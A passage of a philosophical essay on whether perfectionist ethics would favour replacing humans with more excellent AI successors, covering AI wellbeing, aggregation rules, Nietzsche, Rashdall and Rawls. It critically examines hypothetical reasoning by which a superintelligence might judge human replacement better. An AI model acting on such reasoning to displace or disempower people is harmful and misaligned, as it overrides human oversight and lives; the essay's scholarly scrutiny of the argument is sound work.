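Its main thought experiment supposes that the Neanderthals never died out. They live among us, match us in intellect and command of language, and form lifelong friendships with humans, but cannot interbreed with us. If what is good for us depends on our being human, then what is good for your Neanderthal neighbour is fundamentally different from what is good for you. This seems absurd. One could as easily claim that nomads and settled peoples have fundamentally different goods because only one group flourishes as nomads.

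The example works equally well if the neighbours are machines with minds like ours. We learn less from it about successors, because the neighbours are our equals by stipulation. Someone could agree that species doesn't matter when minds are similar and still think that a vastly more powerful mind has a different sort of good.

A natural alternative to "human" is "responsible agent", meaning a being that can step back from its desires and ask which of them to act on. The nineteenth-century philosopher T. H. Green held a similar view. According to the 2024 proposal, this capacity explains why we can hold people responsible for what they do, but not why things go well or badly for them. The proposal's own candidate is "valuer", meaning a being that cares about some things for their own sake. A valuer flourishes to the extent that it gets those things, provided its values are coherent and the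 things are worth caring about. On this view, nobody can flourish in a life that doesn't appeal to them.

The change of category also explains why simple pleasures can be good for someone. When P. G. Wodehouse's Bertie Wooster spends a restful afternoon throwing cards into a top hat, he develops no important human capacity, but the afternoon is good for him because it is what he wants.

An artificial being could be a valuer, so the proposal puts humans and successors in one category. It also gives the intellect no special place. If there is nothing wrong with caring about card-throwing, Bertie may flourish as fully as a successor that proves a theorem it wanted to prove. A more capable being would be better at getting what it wanted, but might also want things that were much harder to get. The shared category therefore need not favour the successors.

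### Perfectionism applied to AI agents

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) ask what perfectionism implies for existing AI systems. They focus on language agents, which are programs that give a language model a memory, goals and a way to plan.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's example for perfectionism is Voyager, an agent built on the language model GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft. Its designers gave it the goal of discovering as many different things as possible and becoming the best Minecraft player in the world. Whenever Voyager works out how to make a new object, it adds the instructions to a library of skills and can then use them as a single step in making something harder. It works up to diamond equipment this way. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe Voyager as an agent designed to perfect its own capacities, and conclude that perfectionism suggests systems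 like it could come to have a significant amount of wellbeing.

They agree that each form of life has its own capacities to perfect. But they expect AI agents to share many of ours, including the capacities to reason, socialise, make art and accumulate knowledge, although perhaps not our emotional capacities. So an artificial agent might have a good of its own on the kind-relative reading, and the shared capacities would let us compare it with humans on a common scale.

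Choosing a category is no easier for Voyager than for people. It may be a nearly perfect Minecraft player, but it is far from a perfect reasoner. Unlike humanity, Voyager was given a purpose by its designers, but a purpose is not enough to give a thing a good of its own. A sharp knife serves its purpose well but is not better off for being sharp. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can deny that the knife has wellbeing because they think wellbeing depends partly on having a mental life. They also argue that language agents have beliefs and desires. Whether Voyager's skill is good for it therefore depends at least as much on the philosophy of mind as on perfectionism.

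### The perfected mouse

If the kind-relative reading measures excellence by the proportion of its potential that a being achieves, a mouse that does everything a mouse can do is more excellent than any human who leaves a talent undeveloped. Even the most accomplished human possible could only equal it. This is a problem for the kind-relative reading, even though it may seem to protect humans from the charge that successors would do better.

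In *Capacity for Welfare Across Species*, the philosopher Tatjana Višak argues that animals of every species have the same capacity for welfare, so a contented mouse could be "just as well off as a happy human" (reviewed in Faria 2024). Opponents such as Shelly Kagan think that animals with greater cognitive capacities are generally better off because they can have goods like friendship and achievement. Višak asks why a solitary animal should be worse off for lacking relationships that are not part of its life. Humans could likewise ask why they should be worse off than their successors for lacking goods that only those successors can enjoy.

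Višak writes about welfare, so a perfectionist might grant that the mouse is as well off as a human but deny that its life is as excellent. Her view also gives humans less protection than it first appears to. She thinks a longer life offers more welfare, so a cat is worse off than a human who is equally happy at each moment, because the cat dies sooner. By the same reasoning, a successor that lived happily for ten thousand years would be far better off than any of us.

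A perfectionist might instead refuse to compare the mouse with the human, just as we can't tell who is the better student from one student's full marks in a spelling test and another's 60 per cent in a physics exam. This avoids the embarrassing ranking, but only by giving up every ranking between kinds, including ones most people want to keep. The perfectionist would then have no reason to think the world would lose excellence if thriving mice took our place.

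The third possibility is to rank natures as well as how fully beings develop them. Human nature might rank above mouse nature because it includes reason, so that even a human who has only partly developed that nature outranks a perfect mouse. But if greater powers of reason put our nature above a mouse's, they probably put a successor's nature above ours. To rank humans above mice without ranking successors above humans, a perfectionist needs a feature that we have, that mice lack, and that successors would have no more of than we do.

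### Beings that are easy to perfect

If excellence means fully developing one's own nature, engineers could produce it with very few resources. They might design a being whose only capacity was to recognise birdsong, then supply every recording it needed to do this perfectly. Thousands of these beings might run on the energy that one person uses. A perfectionist who cared about the total amount of fulfilled nature would have to prefer them to both humans and brilliant successors.

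Višak faces a similar objection about insects. If insects have the same capacity for welfare as we do, and a warmer planet would contain vastly more of them, perhaps we should promote climate change. Faria replies that most insects die young and painfully, so more of them would probably mean more misery. That reply doesn't work for the birdsong recognisers, because their designers could spare them early and painful deaths. Višak replies that we cannot compare existing with never existing in terms of what is good for an individual, so we have no reason to create insects for the sake of their welfare. Perfectionists can use Višak's reply if they think excellence is good only for whoever has it, but not if they think it has impersonal value, because then it can be good without benefiting anyone.

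Another way to resist is to ignore artificially altered natures. *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species*, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, discusses a pig genetically engineered into a "superpleasure machine". We can't learn anything about the value of normal pigs from the possibility of such a pig, so the report counts only the variation that is normal for a species. This is sensible when a charity is deciding which farm animals to help, but it does not exclude a new kind of being for which recognising birdsong perfectly would be normal.

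Hurka's way of identifying essences excludes some cases. Designers cannot make a being's nature simple by describing it simply, because its essence is whatever explains its behaviour. If the birdsong recogniser ran on a general reasoning system, reasoning would be part of its nature, and it would be far from perfect however well it knew its birds. But Hurka's method does not exclude beings that really are simple. A perfectionist could insist that very simple natures are worth little even when fully developed, but that again requires a scale for comparing natures. The objection is therefore serious for anyone who combines the kind-relative reading with impersonal value.

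### One list of goods, and goods that resist ranking

Objective-goods perfectionism avoids the problem of natures because it doesn't derive its goods from the kind of being that has them. Knowledge is one of these goods, and mice, humans and successors may each have some of it.

*Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species* supports a single theory of welfare for all animals by tracing goods that seem specific to one species back to more general ones. The philosopher Richard Kraut observes that unimpeded flying is good for birds, which may suggest that different creatures need different lists of goods. But flying may be good for birds only because it lets them move freely, which is also good for fish, and moving freely may be good only because it lets animals do other things. Fish are unlikely to engage in theoretical contemplation, but it could still be on the list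 as a good that they cannot reach. A perfectionist who reasons the same way about excellence will treat human limits as limits on how much of the good we can attain, and successors would have fewer of these limits.

A threshold could stop the scale from favouring successors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a successful life plausibly requires only a certain level of goods such as friendship, knowledge and aesthetic experience. Humans can reach that level and mice probably cannot. If nothing above it made a life more successful, we could rank above mice without ranking below successors. The kind-relative reading lacked a feature like this. The threshold is more convincing as an account of a successful life than of everything valuable, because someone who thinks a great discovery makes the world better will probably think a greater one makes it better still.

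A list with several goods also raises the question of whether we can weigh them against each other. John Finnis and Joseph Raz think some goods are incomparable, so that neither is better and they are not equally good. A life rich in friendship and a life rich in understanding might be like this. If the two were equally good, a slight improvement to one would make it the better life. But adding one pleasant evening with friends does not seem to make the first life better than the second, which suggests that they are not equal.

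Suppose our successors understood far more than we do but had no friends. If friendship and understanding are incomparable, we might be unable to rank their world above ours. This problem arises only if humans do better on at least one good on the list, since otherwise there is nothing to trade off. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that AI agents may lack emotional capacities, which could affect friendship, but designers might one day add them.

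Even if friendship and understanding are often impossible to rank, they may still be comparable when the differences are large enough. A lifelong friendship is surely worth more than knowing one more digit of pi. Similarly, an enormous advantage in understanding might outweigh a slight disadvantage in friendship.

Even where incomparability prevents a ranking, it gives a superintelligence no reason to keep humans. Someone who finds that neither a career in law nor one in music is better is free to choose either. Similarly, if a superintelligence considered only how good each world would be, and could not rank our world against a world of successors, it would have no reason to replace us, but it would do nothing wrong by its own standards if it did.

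## How should excellence be added up across many beings?

Even if one scale measures excellence in every kind of being, and successors score higher on it than we do, the replacement argument still needs its fifth premise, that more excellence is better than less. Hurka finds this premise natural for a perfectionist. He thinks it may be reasonable to settle for enough pleasure, but nobody would expect the Olympic motto to be "moderately fast, moderately strong." However, the motto is about how well each athlete performs, so it doesn't help us decide whether one superb sprinter is better than ten good ones. That question matters here because replacing humans would probably change the number of beings as well as how excellent they are.

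Perfectionists therefore need a rule for combining the scores. They disagree about which rule is right, and the choice can decide whether humans or successors rank higher.

### A hundred units of resource

Three hypothetical worlds each have 100 units of resources. A human uses 1 unit and reaches an excellence of 10, while a successor uses 10 units and reaches 60. World A contains 100 humans, and world B contains 10 successors. World C divides its resources equally between the two kinds of being, so it contains 50 humans and 5 successors.

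| Rule | A: 100 humans | B: 10 successors | C: 50 humans, 5 successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of all the scores | 1,000 | 600 | 800 |
| Average score | 10 | 60 | 14.5 |
| Highest score only (maximax) | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| Total of the squared scores | 10,000 | 36,000 | 23,000 |
| Average score times square root of population | 100 | 190 | 108 |

Only the order within each row matters, because the rules use different units. The all-human world comes first under the total rule and last under every other rule.

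Excellence can in principle be measured, though giving it a number may seem absurd. Hurka offers a rough model for the pursuit of goals, which he doesn't want anyone to take literally. Each goal a person achieves earns one unit, plus another for each goal that serves, directly or indirectly, as a means to it. Someone who achieves seven unconnected goals earns seven units. If she instead achieves one main goal by means of two others, and each of those by means of two more, she earns 17 units. The four goals at the bottom earn 1 each, the two in the middle 3 each and the main goal 7.

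The model also gives large, organised plans disproportionately high scores. Adding one more layer would produce 15 goals worth 49 units, so roughly doubling the number of goals almost triples the score. If successors can carry out much bigger plans than we can, a scale like this will give them a good deal of extra credit before anyone applies an aggregation rule.

### Adding and averaging

The total rule is the simplest. Hastings Rashdall, an English philosopher and theologian, held a version he called "ideal utilitarianism". He thought an act is right if it tends to produce at least as much good overall as any alternative, and he counted virtue, intellectual activity and affection as goods alongside pleasure (Skelton 2016, *Rashdall, Hastings*).

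In the example, each successor is worth six humans but uses the resources of ten, so the total rule ranks A first. That ranking depends on how much each successor uses. If a successor used only 5 units, the same resources would support 20 of them, with a total of 1,200 points, and the rule would favor the successors. The break-even point is 6 units, where each unit of resources yields 10 points whether it supports humans or successors. This gives humans little protection, because engineers keep finding ways to get more computation out of the same energy, while the amount of food a person needs stays about the same.

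Adding up excellence also gives little support to sharing resources between humans and successors. The mixture, C, can never beat both A and B, because if one kind of being produces more excellence per unit of resources, each unit moved to that kind raises the total. A mixture could come first only if the example left something out, such as resources that humans could live on but successors had no use for.

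The total rule can also count against creating superior beings. Suppose engineers could make very simple beings with an excellence of 0.1, and one unit of resource would support a thousand of them. A hundred units would then support 100,000, with a total excellence of 10,000, ten times the total for A and more than sixteen times the total for B. This is a perfectionist version of Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population of people with wonderful lives, some much larger population would be better even though everyone in it had a life barely worth living.

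Hurka rejects the total rule because of this conclusion, which he finds even more repellent for perfectionist values than for others. A huge crowd of slightly contented beings has a great deal of contentment in total, but beings that each grasp one trivial fact do not seem to achieve any excellence, however many of them there are.

Averaging avoids the problem, since the simple beings would have an average of 0.1. But under this rule, the mere existence of humans makes the world worse. Five successors on their own have an average of 60, and adding 50 humans lowers it to 14.5, even if the humans take nothing from the successors and do them no harm. The rule also gives no weight to the number of beings. One successor has the same average as ten, so a superintelligence that used the rule would see no loss in leaving nine tenths of the world's resources idle.

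We seem to average when we judge some kinds of achievement. Hurka mentions Nietzsche's advice to die at the right time and not hang on like an apple left on the branch past its best. Sports fans often think better of an athlete's career if it ends soon after its peak. Few people would say that several more pleasant years made a life worse, so averaging seems specific to excellence.

If we judged humanity's history like an athlete's career, we might conclude that our species should stop near its peak. But we could not infer from this who should come next, and a retired athlete does not owe her place on the team to the fastest person available. The same reasoning would also apply to our successors once they had passed their own peak.

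### Counting only the best

Maximax is the rule that counts only the best individual or the few best. Hurka named it by contrast with Rawls's "maximin" principle, under which society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. Hurka thinks Nietzsche held maximax throughout his career.

Under this rule, B and C tie because the best being in each has a score of 60. A world of one successor and 90 humans ties with them for the same reason. A superintelligence that cared only about the best individual would have no reason to remove those 90 people, unless their resources could make the successor better, but it would also have no reason to keep them.

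Hurka also considers a "lexical" version, in which we first make the best individual as excellent as possible, then the second best, and so on. This breaks the tie in favor of B. B and C are equal for the first five places, but the sixth-best being in B is a successor with a score of 60, while the sixth-best in C is a human with a score of 10. Hurka thinks simple maximax is closer to Nietzsche's view, since Nietzsche seems to give the achievements of lesser people no value, even as a tie-breaker.

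Maximax becomes much harsher when more resources would make the best individual better. Hurka observes that even if everyone had the same talents, society would do better under this rule to pick a few people arbitrarily and devote all its energies to them. Ninety-nine of the hundred humans in A would then exist to serve the other one. The successors would be no more secure than we are. If ten units of resources support a being with a score of 60 and a hundred would support one with a score of 61, maximax implies that nine of the ten successors in B should give up their share to the tenth.

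As evidence that Nietzsche accepted maximax, Hurka cites an early essay, *Schopenhauer as Educator*, in which Nietzsche wrote that "mankind must work continually at the production of individual great men". *Beyond Good and Evil* describes a healthy aristocracy that accepts with a good conscience the sacrifice of countless people for its sake. Hurka thinks maximax also explains why Nietzsche praises selfishness in some people and condemns it in others. On this view, the best people should mostly pursue their own perfection, limited only by duties to their equals, while everyone else should sacrifice themselves for the best.

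Other readers have tried to soften this view. Walter Kaufmann thought Nietzsche cared about the best individuals because he believed that most lives have no value, however many are added together. On that reading, Nietzsche could be summing value across all lives. Hurka replies that Nietzsche writes in *Beyond Good and Evil* of reducing ordinary people to incomplete human beings, which implies that they had some perfection to lose. James Conant suggests that great individuals matter because they can inspire the rest of us to live better. But in the passage Conant relies on, Nietzsche goes on to tell us to live for the rarest specimens and not for the majority, and Hurka doubts that an egalitarian would have written that.

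Rutherford (2018), in *Nietzsche as Perfectionist*, objects to the whole interpretation. In the early essay, Nietzsche assumes that nature has a goal, its own self-knowledge, which he later stopped believing. He also asks us to promote the philosopher, the artist and the saint within ourselves as well as in others, so he isn't telling ordinary people to ignore their own development. The passage about aristocracy describes how aristocrats see themselves, and Nietzsche can report their attitude without recommending it to everyone. In a note in the *Genealogy of Morals*, which Hurka also cites, Nietzsche denies that the good of the majority automatically has the higher value. Rutherford points out that this is different from saying that the good of the few has the higher value and that the majority should act accordingly.

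Rutherford also finds it ironic to attribute maximax to Nietzsche, because Nietzsche attacks moralities that tell people to give up their own good for others, and maximax demands this of nearly everybody. On Rutherford's alternative reading, a "noble" person creates an ideal and measures other things by it. Rutherford argues that such an ideal belongs to one individual and cannot be shared, so it can't give all of humanity a common task. Lorenzini (2024) continues the debate in *Nietzsche's Genealogical Perfectionism*, arguing for reading the *Genealogy* as perfectionist in the sense associated with the American essayist Ralph Waldo Emerson.

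Rutherford seems right about the passage on aristocracy, and Hurka has a stronger argument than Conant. But much of the dispute doesn't affect whether humans should be replaced, because a rule can be true even if the philosopher famous for it never held it. The most relevant point is Rutherford's claim that Nietzsche thought human beings create all value. If Rutherford is right, Nietzsche would have rejected the assumption that there are moral truths for a superintelligence to find, and it would be a mistake to cite him as an authority on them.

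Hurka's better argument for taking maximax seriously does not depend on Nietzsche. It is that maximising a society's highest achievements has some appeal, which Hurka admits is disturbing, while maximising the happiness of its happiest members has none. People who know almost nothing about the average standard of painting in Renaissance Florence still consider the period great because of a handful of artists. But they probably would not think those artists made up for ignorance and misery elsewhere no matter how much there was, so their view may be milder than maximax.

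### Giving greater excellence extra weight

On the milder view, everyone's excellence counts, but greater excellence counts disproportionately more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two versions. On the simple version, a life with twice the excellence has twice the value, which is the same as the total rule. On the complex version, it has more than twice the value, because excellence is weighted by a multiplier that grows with the level someone has already reached.

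Squaring each score is one way to do this. A rise from 9 to 10 then adds 19 to the value of the world, and a rise from 99 to 100 adds 199. Each successor in the example counts as much as 36 humans, although it is only six times as excellent. B therefore comes first even though a successor needs many more resources than a human, and it would stay first until a successor needed 36 units. Under the total rule, B would come first only if a successor needed fewer than six units.

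The American philosopher Thomas Nagel defends something like this view for human societies. He thinks a society should try to create and preserve the best things it can, and that this is as important as spreading what is merely good enough. To do this, it has to use natural differences between people, encourage specialisation and accept that some will accomplish more than others. He adds that no acceptable egalitarianism would let haute cuisine or exquisite houses disappear just because not everyone can have them.

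Nagel's view falls well short of supporting replacement. He discusses what a society does for some of its own members, who may share what they produce with the rest. His examples also concern the survival of fine things, which usually requires only some of a society's resources. A world could maintain several superb kitchens and still feed everybody. Someone could agree with Nagel and conclude that a superintelligence should create a few successors while leaving humans most of what they have, as long as it was not also trying to maximize the amount of the best things.

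It is also unclear how large the multiplier should be. Squaring is convenient, but nothing about excellence justifies squaring it rather than cubing it. If the scale resembles Hurka's model of goals, it already gives complex achievements disproportionate weight, and squaring it may count the same merit twice. The view also has an awkward consequence for successors, because the case for replacing humans could become a case for replacing the successors with a single mind. Suppose that one mind could use all 100 units and reach an excellence of 600. The total rule would rank it equal to the ten successors in B, but the squaring rule would give it a score of 360,000, ten times theirs.

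Parfit considered a stronger priority for excellence as a way out of the Repugnant Conclusion. On this view, a change can make things worse by destroying one of "the best things in life", even if it brings a great net benefit to the people it affects. If Mozart's music is one of those things, no amount of mild pleasure or minor accomplishment makes up for losing it. A world with vast numbers of simple beings could then never be better than a smaller world with great art.

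Whether Parfit's priority for the best things favors superior beings depends on which things are best and who can have them. If successors could have some of the best things and humans never could, no number of human lives would make up for the absence of successors. But if successors were brilliant scientists with no music and no love, replacing us could be a change for the worse, because it would destroy some of the best things humans have. The priority protects the goods themselves, so it would protect humans only as long as no other beings could enjoy those goods or create better ones.

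The difficulty is that the best things shade gradually into the nearly best. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is that seeing a Picasso might be better than seeing a Braque, but surely not infinitely better. Parfit accepted that such counterexamples were a problem. A perfectionist can use a finite multiplier instead, but Hurka has pointed out that the Repugnant Conclusion then returns. Squaring the scores, for example, only raises the number of simple beings needed to outweigh the best lives. Each simple being with an excellence of 0.1 is then worth 0.01, so 3.6 million of them equal the ten successors in B, and a larger number outweighs them.

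### Counting added lives for less

Hurka prefers a compromise between adding and averaging. On his view, extra lives make the world better, but each further life of the same quality adds less than the one before. Adding ten great mathematicians to a world that has ten would therefore improve it more than adding ten to a world that has a million.

The last row of the table uses one simple formula of this kind, the average multiplied by the square root of the number of beings. This falls between the total, which is the average multiplied by the full number, and the average itself, which doesn't depend on the number. A gets 10 × 10, or 100, and B gets 60 × 3.16, or about 190.

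This formula gives the same ranking as squaring the scores whenever everyone in a world is equally excellent. (Squaring 100 gives 10,000, and squaring the unrounded figure for B gives 36,000.) Two perfectionists could therefore agree about humans and successors, one because she gives extra weight to greatness and the other because he gives less weight to numbers.

They would disagree about living together. If we square the scores and add them, humans always make the world better as long as they cost the successors nothing, because every human contributes another 100. Under the square-root formula they can make it worse. Five successors alone score about 134, but five successors and 50 humans score only 108. In a large population, a newcomer raises the value only if its excellence is more than about half the existing average, and a human with a score of 10 falls well short of half of 60. (A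 perfectionist who applied the discount separately to each kind of being would judge the mixed world much more favourably.)

This result is uncomfortable for anyone who chose the compromise because it seemed moderate. The compromise shares the worst feature of averaging, which is that the presence of less excellent beings can lower the value of a world they do not harm. The square-root formula also does not escape the Repugnant Conclusion, because its value keeps growing, slowly, as the population grows. To escape it, the benefit of extra numbers would have to level off completely, and the rule would then work almost exactly like averaging in any very large population. There are already more than eight billion humans, so on such a rule the loss of half of them might hardly reduce the value of the world if the average stayed the same.

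Hurka also examines a "single-peak" view, on which the first achievement of a perfectionist good is worth more than any later one. This fits some of our practices, such as remembering who first climbed Everest but forgetting most later climbers, though some of them may have climbed better. It also explains why a second, independent discovery of a theorem seems less important than the first, however much intelligence it required.

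The table has no row for this view because the scores do not record who did what first. On this view, successors that only repeated what humans had done would add little, even if they did it faster and more elegantly. Successors that reached goods no human had reached would add a great deal, but once a few had done so, a million more doing the same would not add much. The view therefore supports creating a few successors that seek new goods more than it supports filling the available space with successors.

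Valuing achievements for being first gives a superintelligence little reason to keep the humans who are already here. Humans were first to prove that there are infinitely many primes, and that would still count as a first even if we all disappeared. Our past firsts give a superintelligence a reason to rate humanity's history highly. To give it a reason to keep us, we would have to be likely to achieve something else before anyone else did.

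### Rashdall and the danger of ranking people

In *The Theory of Good and Evil*, the 1907 book that set out ideal utilitarianism, Rashdall wrote that a higher life for a much smaller number of white people would require sacrificing the well-being, and perhaps eventually the existence, of countless people whose races he ranked lower. His racist argument has the same form as the replacement argument. One group supposedly realises more of what is good, and the world is too small for both, so the other group must give way.

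Much of the fault in Rashdall's proposal lies with its ranking of races. No race has a lesser capacity for knowledge, virtue or affection, and once we correct the scores, the total rule condemns what he proposed. Suppose that 100 people each have an excellence of 10, and 90 of them would be sacrificed for the other ten. The total would rise only if the survivors came to average more than 100.

Rashdall's arithmetic looks doubtful even if we accept his ranking. The total rule justifies sacrificing a great many people for a few only if the few are better by a larger factor than the many outnumber them. Hurka asks whether claims about unequal talent can support as much inequality as perfectionists like Rashdall have defended, or whether they tacitly relied on maximax or something close to it. If Rashdall did, he favored the supposedly superior group twice, by scoring its members higher and by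 using a rule that gives priority to the highest scores.

Rashdall's factual mistakes are only part of the problem. Even if his ranking had been true, most of us would still think the sacrifice appalling, and the total rule doesn't explain why. Successors such as a superintelligence might really be more excellent than we are. The people they threatened might then be unable to object that the ranking was wrong, as the people threatened by Rashdall's reasoning could.

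Rashdall's own theory gave him some ways to resist his conclusion. According to Skelton, he used the value of kindness and affection to explain why it is wrong to kill old or sick people who have become a burden to the community. He could have said the same about the people he was prepared to sacrifice. He also agreed that we should accept a very small loss of total good for a much more equal distribution. He reasoned that equality has no value in itself, but that a will to distribute things justly is a virtue, and so a good that can outweigh the loss. Skelton replies that if equal distributions have no value, it is hard to see why a will to produce them should have any.

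Even if Rashdall could answer this, a good disposition would be only one more item in the total. The value of treating humans kindly or justly might outweigh a small gain in excellence, but it would not outweigh a large enough one.

Rashdall's example therefore refutes his ranking but not the total rule, at least if the rule is only about which outcomes are better. But the example counts heavily against using that rule alone to decide how to treat people. Those who rank whole populations by excellence also tend to put their own group first, as Rashdall did, which is a good reason to be suspicious of scores drawn up by successors or by the companies that build them.

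### Rawls's objection and the replies

Rawls objected to perfectionism as a basis for politics. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own talents, religion or idea of a good life. He thought they would refuse to let the state pursue excellence for its own sake, because it might restrict their freedom or take their share of resources to promote values they turned out not to hold.

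In his later work, Rawls put more weight on the fact that intelligent people who think carefully and in good faith still reach different conclusions about how to live. He and his followers infer from this a principle of state neutrality, which holds that political principles should not rest on any one of these conclusions, because they need the support of citizens who hold the others.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the more sophisticated critics of perfectionist politics grant, for the sake of argument, that perfectionists are right about what is good. They object to governing people by a truth that those people can reasonably reject. If this objection is correct, a superintelligence could know the moral truth, including that successors are more excellent than we are, and still have no right to run human society on that basis.

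The perfectionist Joseph Raz replies that valuable ways of life often need political support, and that a strictly neutral state would let much of what we cherish in our culture die out. Other perfectionists reply that neutrality is neither necessary nor sufficient for social stability, or that its supporters value agreement too highly. These replies are reasonable when the question is whether to subsidise opera, but they are less persuasive about replacement, since a human who pays a little tax for operas she dislikes can still live as she chooses.

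Another reply concerns respect. Rawls's followers often say that the state insults citizens when it acts on values they reject. Perfectionists answer that we can respect people without respecting all their opinions, and that a state respects its citizens as rational beings if it gives them sound reasons and lets them think again. Martha Nussbaum objects that people's deepest beliefs are so much a part of their search for meaning that when the state belittles those beliefs, it treats the people who hold them as less than equal. Whoever is right, giving reasons seems inadequate when the proposal is to replace us. A superintelligence might patiently explain why our land would do more good if others had it, but that would not amount to treating us as equals.

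Some perfectionists accept a limited form of neutrality. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a principle that the state should be neutral between ideals that have followers in the society, suit its circumstances and cannot be ranked by reason as better or worse than one another. If human and superhuman ways of life were incomparable, this principle would give a superintelligence a reason not to promote the successors' way of life over ours. It would give no such reason if the successors' way of life were better.

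Other replies try to show that perfectionism was never as elitist as its critics suppose. Spinoza held that the most important goods, such as understanding, are not competitive, because my grasp of a proof takes nothing away from yours. But minds need electricity to grasp the proof, and they do compete for that. T. H. Green thought that great inequality damages the rich as well as the poor, since human beings fully develop only in a society of rough equals. Having servants may make human masters worse people, but we have no particular reason to expect inequality to damage artificial minds, which might not need our company at all. A perfectionist can also refuse to give greater excellence any extra weight, and count a rise from 9 to 10 the same as a rise from 99 to 100. This takes her back to the total rule, under which humans are safe only while a successor needs more than 6 units.

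Rawls noted that perfectionism is usually only one part of a moral theory, which other principles can balance. A perfectionist who accepts such principles can keep whichever aggregation rule she finds most plausible and deny that we should always bring about the best outcome. But Rawls's argument is hard to extend to replacement as a whole. He imagines people choosing principles for a society in which all of them will live. A and B have no inhabitants in common, so no single group of people could meet to choose between them. The argument applies more easily once humans and successors both exist and must share a world, because each side could then ask what principles it would accept if it did not know which kind of being it was.

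## Would successors' knowledge and achievements be worth more than ours?

The fourth premise of the replacement argument claims that successors could realise more of what is good, per unit of resource, than humans do. This assumes that more capable beings would earn higher scores in the aggregation. They would no doubt produce more theorems and better engines, but perfectionists usually value somebody's knowing a theorem, or somebody's feat in proving it, rather than the theorem itself. A machine might produce theorems without anyone knowing them or accomplishing a feat by proving them.

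### What makes something an achievement

Achievement is on most lists of objective goods, yet until recently philosophers wrote little about what it is. In *Featured Philosop-her*, Bradford (2016) summarises the theory from her book *Achievement*, which defines an achievement as a difficult process that someone carries out competently and that ends in a product.

An achievement can be great even if its product is worth nothing. Standing on top of Everest has no value in itself, but Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay achieved something great by climbing it. Had they taken a helicopter to the same spot, they would have achieved hardly anything. Similarly, winning at chess is an achievement, unlike winning the lottery.

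The competence condition excludes people who struggle towards a goal while badly confused about what they are doing. Bradford considers requiring instead that the process reliably produce its result, but rejects this because many real achievements need luck, such as discovering penicillin or winning a race against many very good runners.

Bradford uses a form of human-nature perfectionism to explain why difficulty, which we usually try to avoid, could make something valuable. She argues that the will, like reason, is a characteristic human capacity, and that people exercise it most when they do difficult things. Competence also draws on reason, and a valuable product, such as a cure for a disease, adds further value. Her view seems to imply that we have a reason to wash our clothes in a basin with a washboard. Bradford replies that people do choose difficult tasks in their free time, such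 as baking bread when they could easily buy better, and that we usually have more valuable achievements to pursue than washing clothes by hand. But hobbies are weaker evidence than they look, because most people enjoy them, and it is hard to tell whether they value the difficulty or the fun.

### When everything is easy

Tying shoelaces is difficult for Jim, the one-armed man in Bradford's example, so it is an achievement for him but not for someone with two good hands. Difficulty depends on who is doing the task, and a being that found everything easy would achieve very little. If a successor could prove in a second, without strain, theorems that would each take a human mathematician ten years, it could fill a library with these proofs and still have achieved less than a child who learns to read.

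Someone who finds this absurd might measure a task's difficulty by how much effort it would take others. We admire Mozart partly because other people can't write like that however hard they try, and we don't think less of a piece because it came to him easily. But then the difficulty of the successor's proof depends on who we compare the successor with, since the proof would be astonishing for a human mathematician but routine for another successor. We don't praise adults for outrunning toddlers, which suggests that we should compare beings with their equals. In that case, the successor still gets little credit for the proof.

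A successor could also move on to harder problems. Mathematics won't run out of them, and some would presumably strain any mind. If the value of an achievement depends only on the share of its strength a being uses, the achievement of a successor working at its limit is worth the same as that of a human working at hers, and worth less per unit of resource if the successor needs more energy. The successor's achievements could be worth more on Bradford's theory, which also counts the exercise of reason and the value of the product. But greater powers of reason make them worth more only if a common scale measures reason in beings of different kinds.

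All this assumes that successors can make an effort. An AI system may use more computing power on a harder problem, but that doesn't show it is trying harder, just as a kettle isn't trying harder when it uses more electricity to boil more water. If effort has to feel like something, an unconscious system cannot make any, so nothing it does is an achievement in Bradford's sense. If effort only means sticking with a goal when easier options are available, an unconscious agent might be capable of it. Bradford's theory is about the human will, so it doesn't settle which kind of effort a machine would need.

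### Successors with limits

Shiller allows designers to include whatever imperfections make a creature's life go best. They could also leave successors room for achievement by capping their memory or speed so that they had to work. Succeeding within these limits would be an achievement even if the successor could remove them, just as climbing a mountain is an achievement even if the climber could have hired a helicopter. Successors could also play games. The philosopher Bernard Suits described playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles, and thought people would still have games to play in a utopia where machines did all the work.

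This shows that successors could achieve things, but it gives no reason to think they would achieve more than we do. Humans already have limits, so if engineers slowed a successor down until it struggled as much as a person does, its main remaining advantage would be that it may be cheaper to run.

An engineer could build a mind so weak that adding two and three took all its strength, and run thousands of copies on the energy that one person uses. If the value of an achievement depends only on how much effort it takes relative to the achiever's strength, each copy achieves something great several times a minute. These minds are as unconvincing an example of great achievement as the birdsong recognisers, and for much the same reason. Bradford could reply that they exercise very little reason, so their achievements are worth little. But if exercising more reason makes an achievement worth more,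 the designers of limited successors have grounds to remove the limits, at least until the work becomes too easy.

### Who can know a theorem?

Effort matters much less for knowledge. Someone who sees at a glance why a proof works knows the theorem as well as someone who worked on it for a month. The epistemologists John Greco and Ernest Sosa have argued that knowledge is itself an achievement, because a knower's belief is true as a result of her successfully using her cognitive abilities. Bradford objects that this account is circular, since achieving anything takes competence and competence already involves knowledge. If she is right, a successor could know a great deal without having achieved anything, and perfectionists should assess the two goods separately.

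On most accounts, knowing something requires believing it, which is why a library can contain information without knowing anything. Whether a machine can have knowledge therefore depends on whether it can have beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini review the leading theories of belief and find that almost all of them allow this. Some of these theories define belief without reference to consciousness. On one popular theory, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would get you what you want if it were true. On another, a system has whatever beliefs make its behaviour look rational.

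Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give the example of a language agent that had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party in a simulated town. It met every resident, invited them all and asked what activities they would like. It is hard to describe this behavior without saying what the agent wanted and believed. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has a more demanding theory, on which believing also involves dispositions to have certain experiences, but even on this theory, an unconscious agent of the right sort would be a borderline believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that if advanced aliens arrived, we could know that they had beliefs while still wondering whether they were conscious.

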